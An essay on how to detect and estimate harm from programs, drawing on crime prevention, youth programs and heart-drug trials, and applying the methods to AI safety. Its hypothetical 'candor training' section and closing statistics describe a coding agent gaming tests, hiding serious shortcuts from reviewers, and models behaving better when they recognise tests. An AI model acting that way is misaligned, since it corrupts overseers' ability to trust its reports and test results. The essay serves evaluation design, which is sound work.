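Evidence that a program worked in one place lowers the chance that it will do harm in another, but not to zero. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that the effects of the same type of international development program varied widely. Government programs had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. The data came from 635 papers on 20 types of program, according to *Generalisability*, a guide to designing trials.

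An early version of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quoted in a forum discussion of the same title, reported how well one result predicts the next. After a significant positive result, the next result was significantly positive 32% of the time, not significant 61% of the time, and significantly negative 7% of the time.

That 7% is about twice Welsh and Rocque's rate, even though it applies to programs that had already succeeded once. Part of the gap may arise because Vivalt's data include about 24 estimates per paper, while Welsh and Rocque had roughly one per study.

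### Harm that studies miss

In most of these counts, the most common result is no significant effect. *Europe Needs a Central, Transparent, and Evidence-Based Approval Process* (Faggiano, Allara and colleagues, 2014) reports that only 171 of 503 programs to prevent unhealthy behavior (34%) had even one outcome in their favor. A program without a significant effect may still have helped or harmed slightly, so a count of significant harms can miss many harmful programs.

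Suppose the true effects of a large set of programs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, where positive effects are good. Zero is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, and 25% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so a quarter of these programs would do harm.

Researchers then test each program in one study with a standard error of 0.15. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a study's estimate, and a trial with about 180 participants would have a standard error of 0.15 if effects are measured in standard deviations. A result is significantly harmful if it falls more than 1.96 standard errors below zero, or below −0.294 here.

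The estimates vary more than the true effects because chance error adds to the real differences between programs. The standard deviation of the estimates is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.212. The cutoff for significant harm is (0.294 + 0.10)/0.212 = 1.86 standard deviations below the mean, and 3.2% of the estimates fall below it.

| | True effects | Results with standard error 0.15 | Results with standard error 0.05 |
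|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25.2% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Not significant | – | 78.8% | 39.0% |
| Beneficial | 74.8% | 18.0% | 50.5% |

Of every 1,000 programs, about 252 do harm, and the smaller studies correctly identify only about 28 of them. Most of the harms they miss are small. The average harmful program has an effect of −0.09, which is smaller in size than the typical chance error in one study.

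In the last column of the table, each study has nine times as many participants, which cuts the standard error to 0.05. The programs are the same, but the share that look harmful more than triples. One class of programs can therefore have a higher recorded rate of harm than another just because its studies were larger.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much harm Welsh and Rocque's count might have missed. Suppose all their studies had the same standard error, and the true effects followed a normal curve with a mean of 1.3 standard errors and a standard deviation of 1.5 standard errors. About 36% of the results would then be significantly beneficial and 3.5% significantly harmful, very close to the actual figures. Under these assumptions, 19% of the programs would do harm.

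The 19% estimate depends on its assumptions. The real studies differed greatly in size, and flaws in the non-randomized ones probably made the results vary more than the true effects did. If many programs have almost no effect, a normal curve will also exaggerate how many do harm. But the estimate still shows that a detected rate of 3.4% is compatible with a much higher true rate.

### Whether these rates apply to AI safety

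AI safety has no comparable collection of controlled studies, so a base rate of harm has to come from other fields. There are reasons to expect the true rate in AI safety to be either higher or lower than in those fields.

Competition between AI developers is a reason to expect more harm from alignment work than from crime prevention. Teenagers in a mentoring program don't have rivals who gain from its results, but when one AI company makes its systems more reliable, others may copy the technique or hurry to keep up. The crime prevention figures include no comparable effect. The closest parallel is displacement, in which policing one area pushes crime into the next, and *Crime place policy and politics* found little of it. But burglars can respond to extra police by stealing less, while AI companies have less freedom to hold back because they may go out of business if they fall behind.

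AI safety researchers also get poor feedback. Even therapists, who talk with their patients regularly, are less likely than the patients to notice that treatment is failing, according to research described in *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*. Someone working to prevent an AI catastrophe may never learn whether the work changed its probability. Harmful approaches are also more likely to stay in use because there are few trials of how safety work affects companies or the wider world. Trials give people a reason to drop a bad program, though they may keep it anyway, as happened with Scared Straight.

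On the other hand, researchers can experiment on AI models much more easily than on people, partly because models can be copied. They can train one copy with a safety method and another without it, compare the two, and discard the worse one before anyone uses it. Such tests should help most with mistakes in carrying out a sound idea, such as Google's misapplied training penalty. The original studies of the five harmful drug courts gave little detail about how the courts operated, but Welsh and Rocque suspect similar mistakes there because drug courts generally reduce reoffending. They expect such mistakes to be easier to correct than a program based on a false theory.

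AI safety researchers also discuss in advance how their work might backfire, as Schmied's list and the comments on it show. But expert scrutiny has not been enough to prevent harm in other fields. The school programs drew on established psychological treatments, and some programs still had negative outcomes.

Developers can test alignment work's effects on a trained model with cheap experiments. If they run those experiments and act on the results, the rate of harm at this level could well be lower than in crime prevention. The case for a higher rate is stronger for effects that depend on how companies and their rivals respond, because such experiments can't show those responses. The crime prevention figures can't be used to estimate how much higher that rate might be.

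Even a reliable rate for individual projects would not give the chance that AI safety work as a whole does net harm. In the invented example, each program's effect has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the effects of 20 such programs are independent and add up, the total has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of √20 × 0.15 = 0.67, so the chance of net harm is only about 0.1%. If every program instead has the same unknown effect, the chance remains 25%. AI safety is somewhere in between, because many projects share assumptions and their results reach the same few companies, so one false assumption could make many of them harmful at once.

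## How evaluators look for harm

Evaluators can only count the harms they look for. *Evaluating unintended consequences*, which draws on a workshop with British policymakers and evaluators, says that medical researchers have to monitor and report adverse effects, but most areas of social policy have no system for collecting reports of harm. Between them, medicine and public health have developed ways to look for harm before a program starts, while it runs and after it ends.

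### Mapping possible harms in advance

A logic model is a diagram of how a program should work: what goes into it, what its staff do and how that leads to the intended results. Bonell and colleagues propose that evaluators also draw a dark logic model, which maps how the same program could do harm. They recommend three steps:

1. Think through how staff and participants might respond to the rules, targets and budgets they face.
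2. Compare the program with similar ones, ideally including some that worked and some that did harm.
3. Ask people with local knowledge, such as those who will deliver the program, what could go wrong.

The idea came partly from an evaluation, led by Bonell, of the Young People's Development Programme, which ran in England from 2004 to 2007. Teachers and other professionals referred teenagers aged 13 to 15 who they thought were at risk of pregnancy, drug use or exclusion from school. Youth workers provided lessons, mentoring, sports, arts and health education for several hours a week. *Health outcomes of youth development programme in England* (Wiggins, Bonell and colleagues, 2009) compared 27 program sites with 27 comparison sites matched on region, deprivation and teenage pregnancy rates.

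| Outcome | Program | Comparison | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (young women) | 16% | 6% | 3.55 | 1.32 to 9.50 |
| Caused a pregnancy (young men) | 11% | 11% | 0.86 | 0.35 to 2.07 |
| Truancy, first follow-up | 47% | 29% | 2.13 | 1.22 to 3.72 |
| Truancy, second follow-up | 21% | 15% | 1.53 | 0.64 to 3.66 |
| Monthly drunkenness, second follow-up | 39% | 32% | 1.07 | 0.68 to 1.70 |

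Bonell and colleagues later described the result in the first row as nearly four times as many pregnancies. They seem to have read the odds ratio of 3.55 as a ratio of pregnancy rates. From a starting rate of 6%, that odds ratio corresponds to about three times as many pregnancies. The raw pregnancy rate in the program was about 2.4 times the comparison rate (38 of 244 young women against 13 of 202).

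The study had serious weaknesses. The government had chosen the program sites by competitive bidding, so the evaluators could not assign sites at random. Staff at comparison sites sometimes chose teenagers who were "vulnerable" in general, and who may have been at lower risk of pregnancy than those in the program. Fewer than half of the eligible teenagers in each group completed the final questionnaire, and the evaluators tested so many outcomes that some differences could be due to chance.

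Other flaws should have made the program look better than it was. Its sites had won their funding partly on the quality of their bids, and teenagers who spent longer in the program were more likely to fill in the questionnaires. When the evaluators gave extra weight to the kinds of teenagers who tended to drop out, the odds ratio for pregnancy rose to 5.48. Wiggins and colleagues concluded that the program might have done harm but that the study's flaws could explain at least part of the results. In 2014, Bonell and colleagues called the program "at best ineffective and probably harmful".

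They then applied their three steps to the program in hindsight. The government had set targets for recruiting and keeping teenagers but cared less about whether sites followed the program's design. An evaluator might have predicted that staff would meet the targets by finding teenagers who had to attend. Several sites did this by taking students whom schools sent there instead of to ordinary lessons, and those students may have felt labeled as troublemakers.

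In the comparison step, the evaluators would have found the Carrera program in New York, one of the models for the English program. Carrera's own evaluators had reported fewer pregnancies among its participants. But Carrera recruited teenagers from poor neighborhoods, whereas the English program brought together teenagers whom adults had singled out for risky behavior, as some harmful programs had done before. Managers could have used their local knowledge to warn the evaluators that staff were anxious about the recruitment targets and that many saw the program mainly as a way to fund their existing work.

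It is easier to explain how a harm came about once it is known to have happened. Wiggins and colleagues made a rough check of the captive-audience idea by comparing sites where schools required attendance with sites where it was voluntary. Outcomes did not differ between the two, nor did they vary with hours attended or the site's rated quality. With so few pregnancies, these comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. But nothing in the data supports the idea, and it doesn't explain why only young women did worse. If the evaluators had drawn up a dark logic model beforehand, they would at least have known what to measure, such as whether participants felt labeled or made riskier friends.

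Few evaluators plan for harm in this way. Bonell and colleagues checked the protocols (advance plans) for 43 evaluations that Britain's main funder of such work had supported since 2010. Fourteen did not mention harm. Another 17 would have detected harm only in the outcomes the program aimed to improve. Twelve planned to look for other harms, and only one planned to study how harm arises. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* adopts the three steps but reports that only 15% of protocols for such trials listed the harms the researchers expected.

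A dark logic model can also give false confidence. *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies* (Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in the British workshop disagreed about whether anyone can predict unintended consequences. Some warned that trying to list them all creates an "illusion of control". *Adverse effects of public health interventions* (Lorenc and Oliver) offers a checklist that covers direct, psychological, equity, social and opportunity harms. A checklist makes it harder to forget a whole category, but it can't supply a mechanism that nobody has imagined.

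### Recording harm while a program runs

Counts of bad events need a comparison group, as rates of harm in psychotherapy do. Frantz and colleagues describe a trial of home visits in which researchers identified 12 cases of severe risk, such as a suicidal parent, among families who received visits and 12 among families who did not.

The way researchers ask about harm also matters. Frantz and colleagues first asked parents in their own program one open question about problems, and only 6% of the families gave usable answers. After they switched to a 12-item checklist and improved their procedures, they got answers from all the families. Parents who reported a moderate or severe problem had a follow-up interview, and staff informed the local head of the trial within 24 hours. The team had also listed the problems it expected to be temporary, such as children behaving worse when their parents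 first set new limits.

Thorough recording can produce more data than anyone can use. Frantz and colleagues mention a trial with 180 families of autistic children in which researchers logged 533 moderate or severe events. Trial staff interviewed for *Recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* said that recording events unrelated to the program was a heavy burden, and the study recommends concentrating on events with a strong plausible link to the program. This saves work, but evaluators judge plausibility by their own theory of how the program works, so a harm that theory doesn't predict may go unrecorded.

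Evaluators should also decide which harms they will measure before they see any results. Otherwise they can overlook an unwelcome outcome or search through dozens of outcomes until one looks bad. Reporting standards make such choices easier to spot. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* (Grant, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, 2018) asks researchers who run social and psychological trials to report how they expected the program to work, what unintended consequences they foresaw and whether they specified this in advance. It also asks them to report any rules for stopping the trial early and all important harms in each group.

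Standards don't guarantee good reporting. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced a 2004 checklist for reporting harms, which researchers had not applied consistently.

### A heart drug trial and surrogate outcomes

Heart attack survivors who have many irregular heartbeats are about four times as likely to die as those who don't. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, believing this would prevent sudden death. But according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, researchers had tested the drugs only for their effect on heart rhythm, and a 1983 review of the trials found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths.

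The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats saved lives. DeMets and Friedman explain in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that researchers first tried three drugs on each patient and kept only patients whose irregular beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded in everyone who entered the main trial, according to the heart monitor. Yet 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

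The heart rhythm was a surrogate outcome, like the teenagers' attitudes in the California trial of prison visits. A surrogate can predict the real outcome and still be a bad way to judge a treatment. Irregular beats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them does not repair the damage. A treatment can also affect the real outcome in other ways, and some doctors believed that these drugs could themselves set off a fatal heart rhythm.

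The trial's designers had planned to test only for benefit because proving the drugs harmful was not their main aim. Before enrollment began, the monitoring board, an independent committee that reviews results during a trial, asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm.

In September 1988, the board saw 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other, with the groups identified only by code. Because there were so few deaths, it decided not to find out which group was taking the drugs. In retrospect, the difference was large enough to cross the harm boundary. But hospitals had not yet reported some deaths, and the full count of 22 to 10 would not have crossed it. By April 1989, there had been 33 sudden deaths on encainide or flecainide and 9 on placebo, and the board recommended stopping both drugs, although only about 15% of the deaths expected over the whole trial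 had occurred.

The results for the third drug, moricizine, were slightly favorable at that point, so researchers kept testing it with a new design. In the original trial, every patient had taken an active drug during the initial tryout, so nobody could tell whether the drugs caused deaths in those first weeks. The new design added a placebo group for this period, and 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly within two weeks, compared with 3 on placebo.

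People can also generalize too far from a finding of harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the result for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to patients with other heart conditions, without direct evidence.

### How much evidence is enough to stop

Each time a board checks the results, it has another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, a treatment with no effect would produce a significant result, good or bad, about 14% of the time. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) gives nearly 19% for five checks, but that is the figure for ten. Boards therefore require stronger evidence than usual before they stop a trial early.

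DeMets and colleagues argue that a monitoring board can stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop for benefit. Wrongly declaring a benefit may lead doctors to give many future patients a useless or dangerous drug, whereas if the board wrongly stops a new treatment for harm, patients usually continue with the care they would have had anyway. Once the results have ruled out a worthwhile benefit, patients in the trial also gain nothing from learning whether the treatment is useless or harmful. In a trial of enalapril, given soon after a heart attack, 11.0% of the treated patients died, compared with 10.2% on placebo. That difference could easily be chance, but the board stopped the trial because it was plausible that the drug was harmful and no longer plausible that it was beneficial.

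From the start, MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol for heart failure, required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The board could stop the trial for benefit if the result was at least 3.5 standard errors in the drug's favor, but the boundary for harm began at 2.6 standard errors against it. At any one check, a drug with no effect would cross the benefit boundary by chance about once in 4,300 times and the initial harm boundary about once in 215. Metoprolol crossed the benefit boundary halfway through the trial.

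If the harm boundary is too easy to cross, though, boards will discard good treatments. Early in the ISIS-1 trial of atenolol, another heart drug, deaths were higher in the atenolol group than in the control group by two standard errors. The board let the trial continue, and after 16,000 patients atenolol had reduced deaths by 15%. In a trial of hormone therapy for women with heart disease, the treated group had 1.8 times the placebo group's risk of coronary heart disease after one year, but the risks were about equal after four.

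The case for accepting weaker evidence of harm also depends on whether people already use the treatment. An early, uncertain warning may not persuade doctors to give up a drug they trust. Vesnarinone was popular with heart failure patients and cardiologists, and a small trial had suggested that it more than halved deaths. When a larger trial began to go badly, its board continued past the point where a benefit was likely. The final result was much harder to dismiss, with 292 deaths on the higher dose and 242 on placebo.

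Practice does not always follow this advice. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes nine trials that found harm, most of which used equal boundaries. American regulators expect the threshold for harm to be lower, according to King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*. Participants in the British workshop told Oliver and colleagues that in public policy, evidence of unintended consequences has to meet a higher standard of proof than evidence of success, and that politicians are under pressure not to admit to reversals.

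### Finding harm after a program ends

Some harms appear only years later and others fade, which is why researchers followed the Cambridge-Somerville boys into old age. Long follow-up helps only if the results are published. According to Testing Treatments, some trials had suggested the heart rhythm drugs were lethal, but the results went unpublished for commercial reasons. By one estimate, the drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use.

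A second study can make a surprising harm believable. In a Finnish trial, 3.3% of the male smokers who took beta-carotene developed lung cancer, compared with 2.8% of those on placebo. Many scientists were unconvinced, because earlier observational studies had suggested that beta-carotene prevented cancer. When a similar trial called CARET began to show the same pattern, its board recommended ending treatment early, although the results had not met the trial's stopping criteria. DeMets and colleagues judge that the two trials together were compelling, although CARET's results were not overwhelming by themselves.

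Pooling can also reveal harms too rare for any one study to detect. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of a serious reaction from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. In a trial with 500 people in each group, we would expect an average of one reaction with the treatment and 0.5 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Across forty such trials, we would expect 40 reactions with the treatment and 20 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But this works only if the trials measure the reaction in the same way, and Bonell and colleagues say that evaluators generally don't measure harms consistently.

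### A dark logic model for an alignment technique

Suppose a lab has an AI agent that writes software and sometimes takes shortcuts, such as making a test pass without fixing the bug. The lab invents "candor training", in which the agent writes a report after each task and earns a reward for each shortcut it admits. The reports should help human reviewers find bugs.

The team starts the dark logic model by considering how the agent, the reviewers and the managers might each respond to the new incentives. It then looks at similar techniques, including a penalty that Google misapplied, after which a model left more of its cheating unmentioned. Finally, it consults the reviewers, who say they are overworked and would be tempted to skip any task with a clean report.

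| Intended effect | How it could do harm | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent admits its shortcuts | It admits small ones and hides serious ones | Shortcuts that it took but did not report |
| Shortcuts become less common | It takes more of them, because admitting them earns a reward | All shortcuts, reported or not |
| Reviewers catch more faults | They stop checking work that comes with a clean report | Planted faults that reviewers miss |
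| The company releases a safer agent | It releases sooner, or rivals copy the technique badly | Release dates and accidents across the industry |

The team then trains two copies of the agent, one with candor training and one with the same amount of ordinary training. At four points during training, each copy attempts 2,000 tasks in which researchers can detect shortcuts without relying on the reports. The main harm outcome is the number of tasks with a hidden shortcut, meaning one that the agent took but did not report. A panel with no stake in the technique sees the results labeled A and B, and follows a rule fixed in advance:

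- **Stop for harm** if, at any check, the candor-trained copy has more hidden shortcuts than the other copy by at least 2 standard errors.
- **Adopt the technique** only if, at the last check, it has fewer by at least 3 standard errors.
- **Otherwise**, do not adopt it. The team may redesign it and start a new test.

If the ordinary copy hides shortcuts in 100 tasks, the copy trained for candor would cross the harm boundary at 130 and the benefit boundary at 62. If candor training had no effect, the chance of a false alarm for harm would be about 2.3% at each check and at most about 9% over all four. The 9% figure is close to the 10% default in R-universe's guide to trial software, *Futility and harm bounds for overall survival monitoring*. The chance of adopting a technique with no effect would be about 0.1%.

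Suppose that at the second check, the ordinary copy takes shortcuts in 200 tasks and reports half of them, while the candor-trained copy takes shortcuts in 400 and reports 265. The candor-trained copy reports a larger share, 66% compared with 50%, so a team that used this share as a surrogate outcome would think the technique was working. But it also has more hidden shortcuts, 135 compared with 100, so the panel stops the technique.

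Two training runs can differ by chance, so the team would need several pairs of copies to judge the technique in general. Unlike in a drug trial, no patients are at risk, so the team can keep studying the failed copy after it crosses the harm boundary, as long as nobody uses it for real work.

Laboratories can copy most of these methods, including dark logic models, harm outcomes fixed in advance, incident records and independent panels. They can also give the agent's reports to a random half of the reviewers, use the other half as a control group, and compare how many planted faults each half misses. Funders can require each proposal to include a dark logic model and each grantee to publish bad results. If funders also agreed on common definitions of failure, researchers could pool data on rare failures from many laboratories.

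The last row of the table is different because its control group would be a company or an industry without candor training that was otherwise the same. The English evaluators could find 27 comparison sites roughly like the 27 in the program. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and they can copy one another's techniques, so a comparison company might soon use candor training too. A company could publish its planned release date and testing schedule before adopting candor training, then report any later changes. That would show whether the plans changed, but not whether candor training caused the change.

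## What the statistics can and cannot rule out

Even a well-run trial can show a significant benefit when the true effect is harmful, or an average gain even though many people are harmed. It can also miss a harm because the harm is rare. Statisticians have a formula for each of these problems, but the formulas rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

### Significant results with the wrong sign

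Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use the term Type S error (S for sign) for a significant result in the opposite direction to the true effect. The Type S error rate is the chance that a result has the wrong sign, given that it is significant. Let D be the true effect, taken as positive, and s the standard error. At the usual 5% threshold, a result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the rate is:

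Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / [Φ(−1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 + D/s)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The top of the fraction is the chance of a significant result with the wrong sign, and the bottom is the chance of any significant result.

If the true effect is half the standard error (D/s = 0.5), a study has a 7.21% chance, Φ(−1.46), of a significant result with the right sign and a 0.69% chance, Φ(−2.46), of one with the wrong sign. About 9% of the significant results from such studies would therefore have the wrong sign.

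| True effect, in standard errors | Studies that reach significance | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 9.4 times |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | Under 0.01% | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | About 0.0001% | 1.1 times |

Significant results are most misleading when they come from small studies of small effects, because they are then mostly luck. If the true effect is half a standard error, the estimate reaches significance only when chance adds at least 1.46 standard errors in the right direction or 2.46 in the wrong one. The second is rarer, but it still accounts for 9% of the significant results. A study with four times as many participants has half the standard error, so the same effect becomes one standard error and the share of significant results with the wrong sign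 falls to about 1%. With an effect of 2.8 standard errors, chance would have to add at least 4.76 in the wrong direction, which almost never happens.

A study with thousands of participants can still be too small to measure the effect in question reliably. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of significant results from a survey like this would have the wrong sign. If it were 0.1 points, 46% would, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

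Effects this small relative to the standard error are common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) used the results of 23,747 trials to estimate that the median true effect was 0.84 standard errors and that a quarter were below 0.37. The formula gives a Type S error rate of about 2% for an effect of 0.84 standard errors and about 15% for one of 0.37.

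The formula requires an assumed true effect, though, and someone with a result doesn't know the true effect. To estimate the chance that their result has the wrong sign, they also need to know how large the effects in similar studies tend to be. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, estimated that chance from two collections of studies. For a result that only just reached significance, it was about 9% in psychology and 3% in late-stage drug trials. AI safety has no such collection, so anyone who makes the calculation has to guess the typical effect size.

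The psychologist Daniel Lakens and colleagues think the concept adds little. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, they point out that significant results with the wrong sign occur in at most 2.5% of studies. Even when a study has a poor chance of detecting an effect, such as 33%, only 0.1% of its significant results have the wrong sign. They also object that a skeptic can cast doubt on any finding by assuming a tiny true effect. They would prefer researchers to test whether an effect is larger than the smallest size that matters. In a reply published with Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Gelman still recommends the calculations but says he seldom uses them, because they are mainly for people who select results by significance.

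The 2.5% limit is a share of all studies, while the 9% in the example is a share of significant ones. Many funders and journal readers hear mostly about significant results, so they should care about the second share. The objection about tiny effects is harder to answer in AI safety, where there is little evidence on how large effects usually are. A fair calculation would show the error rate for a range of plausible effect sizes instead of a single convenient one.

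Researchers can reduce sign errors by requiring stronger evidence before they claim a direction. *Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings* (2016) proposes a second, stricter threshold, equal to twice the ordinary threshold multiplied by the highest acceptable rate of sign errors. If that rate is 5%, the stricter threshold is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 2.81 standard errors. This is close to the 3 standard errors that the panel in the candor training example required before adopting the technique. In the 10,000 studies above, the 0.005 threshold would reduce wrong claims from 69 to about 5, but it would also reduce right ones from 721 to about 105.

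### The share of people harmed

Suppose 60% of students pass an exam without tutoring and 70% pass with it. Tutoring might have helped 10 students in every 100 and harmed none, or it might have helped 40 and harmed 30.

| Per 100 students | Pass either way | Pass only with tutoring | Pass only without tutoring | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Most possible harm | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

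In both rows, 60 students would pass without tutoring and 70 would pass with it, so a trial would give the same results in either case. If p₀ is the success rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the share harmed lies between:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The lower limit on the share of people harmed is above zero only if treatment reduces the success rate. The upper limit is the smaller of p₀, the success rate without treatment, and 1 − p₁, the failure rate with it, because everyone harmed would have succeeded without treatment but fails with it. If 60% succeed without treatment and 70% succeed with it, the limits are 0% and 30%.

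No trial measures this share directly, because each student takes the exam either with tutoring or without it. A larger trial would give more precise pass rates for the two groups, but it still couldn't show how the same student would have done otherwise. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes a website testing a new design. If the click rate is 50% under both designs, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

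Covariates, which are characteristics recorded before treatment, can narrow the range. Researchers calculate the limits for each group separately and then average them. In the example, half the students had weak grades before the course and half had strong ones.

| Group | Pass without tutoring | Pass with tutoring | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker students | 25% | 55% | 0% to 25% |
| Stronger students | 95% | 85% | 10% to 15% |
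| All students | 60% | 70% | 5% to 20% |

The overall pass rates haven't changed, but the stronger students did worse with tutoring, so it is now certain that tutoring harmed someone. Perhaps it took time from methods that already worked for those students.

Kallus applied this approach to data from a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counseling from a public agency or counseling from a private company. Based on the overall reemployment rates alone, switching from standard benefits to either kind of counseling might have harmed nobody. When Kallus added covariates, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for chance. Counseling must therefore have left some people out of work six months later who would have found a job with standard benefits alone.

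Combining a trial with data on what happens when people choose for themselves can also narrow the range, as in Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). Suppose that when tutoring is optional, 50 students in every 100 take it, of whom 42 pass and 8 fail. Of the 50 who decline, 15 pass and 35 fail. Students whom tutoring would harm either take it and fail or decline it and pass, so there are at most 8 + 15 = 23 of them. In total, 43 students fail, while the trial showed that only 40 would fail if nobody had tutoring, so tutoring must have caused at least 3 failures. The range shrinks from 0–30% to 3–23%, provided that the students in the two sets of data are alike.

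Tian and Pearl also show that the range shrinks to a single number if the treatment can affect people in only one direction. But for tutoring, that would mean assuming it never makes a student fail, and whether it does is the question we are trying to answer.

These bounds also don't identify the people harmed, and they apply only to people like those in the study. In the simple form above, they don't measure how badly each person was harmed, so a student who misses the pass mark by one point counts the same as one who learns nothing.

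AI models are partly an exception, because researchers can compare copies with and without safety training on the same tasks and count the tasks where the training made the result worse. They would need to repeat each task many times, since a model's answers can vary between runs. But they can't copy the people who use the model. If a new version gives better medical advice on average, the share of users who are worse off for following it is as hard to observe as the share of students harmed by tutoring.

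### What a clean record shows

Sometimes a test finds no harm at all. The rule of three gives the highest rate of harm that is reasonably compatible with such a result. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain it for surgeons. If each of n independent trials has a chance r of causing harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

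r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well when n is above about 30.

If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without causing harm, the 95% confidence upper limit on its rate of harm is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a model with a true rate of 0.3% would have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If people gave that model 10 million tasks a day, it would cause harm about 30,000 times a day. A developer would need about 3 million independent tests without harm to lower the upper limit to one in a million.

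Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind that the tests omit, such as jobs that run for several days, and the model causes harm in half of them. The model could pass every test and still have a failure rate of 0.5% in use, above the rule's limit of 0.3%. If nothing is known about the omitted tasks, the model might fail all of them, and the limit rises to 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%. Running more tests of the same kind cannot bring this limit below 1%. Models that recognize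 tests and behave better in them also violate the assumption.

The trials must also be independent. Developers often make a large test set by rewording a smaller number of scenarios. If the 1,000 tests are 50 scenarios with 20 wordings each, and the wording never changes the model's behavior, there are only 50 independent trials, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%. For a claim about a training method, each training run is only one trial. If a lab trains ten models with a method and none of them turns out worse, the exact formula still gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of runs in which the method backfires.

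The tests must also detect harm when it occurs. If graders notice only half of the harmful answers, 1,000 tests with no reported harm give an upper limit of 0.6% on the true rate of such answers.

Upper limits can also lead to bad decisions if people treat them as estimates. Suppose an old technique causes 5 failures in 10,000 tests and a new one causes none in 100. The new technique's upper limit is 3%, far above the old one's observed rate of 0.05%, but mostly because the new technique has been tested so little. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against such comparisons, and also against combining several limits, because the pessimism accumulates. If a model passes 1,000 tests without causing any of ten kinds of harm, the limit for each kind is 0.3%. Adding the ten limits gives 3%, but the limit for all ten kinds together is still 0.3%.

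*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using whatever else is known about the risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty, instead of relying on a deliberately cautious limit. This works well when there is good evidence from similar cases, but without it the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. For example, two standard assumptions, neither based on evidence about the model, give different results after 1,000 clean tests. Treating every rate of harm as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 0.1%, while putting more weight on rates near 0% and 100% gives about half that.

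### Effects that happen only once

All these methods depend on repetition. The Type S formula needs a standard error, which makes sense only if researchers could repeat the study, and the other two formulas need success rates or a count of independent trials. Tests on a model and trials with users or reviewers can provide these numbers. But the effect of AI safety work on the world's total risk happens only once, and there is no second world without that work to compare with ours.

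Gelman and Carlin define a true effect as what a study would find with an unlimited sample, and they say such a study should be imaginable in some sense. A study that tutors a million students is easy to imagine. A study of total risk would need many worlds like this one, half of them without the safety work. Nobody can collect data from those worlds, so p₀ can't be estimated, and p₁ − p₀ has no estimate or standard error.

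With a single case (n = 1), the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95%, so a world that has so far avoided catastrophe could have faced almost any level of risk. Counting each year as a separate trial doesn't solve the problem. Ten years without a catastrophe would still allow a risk of up to 26% a year, and the years are neither independent nor alike, because each generation of AI systems builds on the last and can do more.

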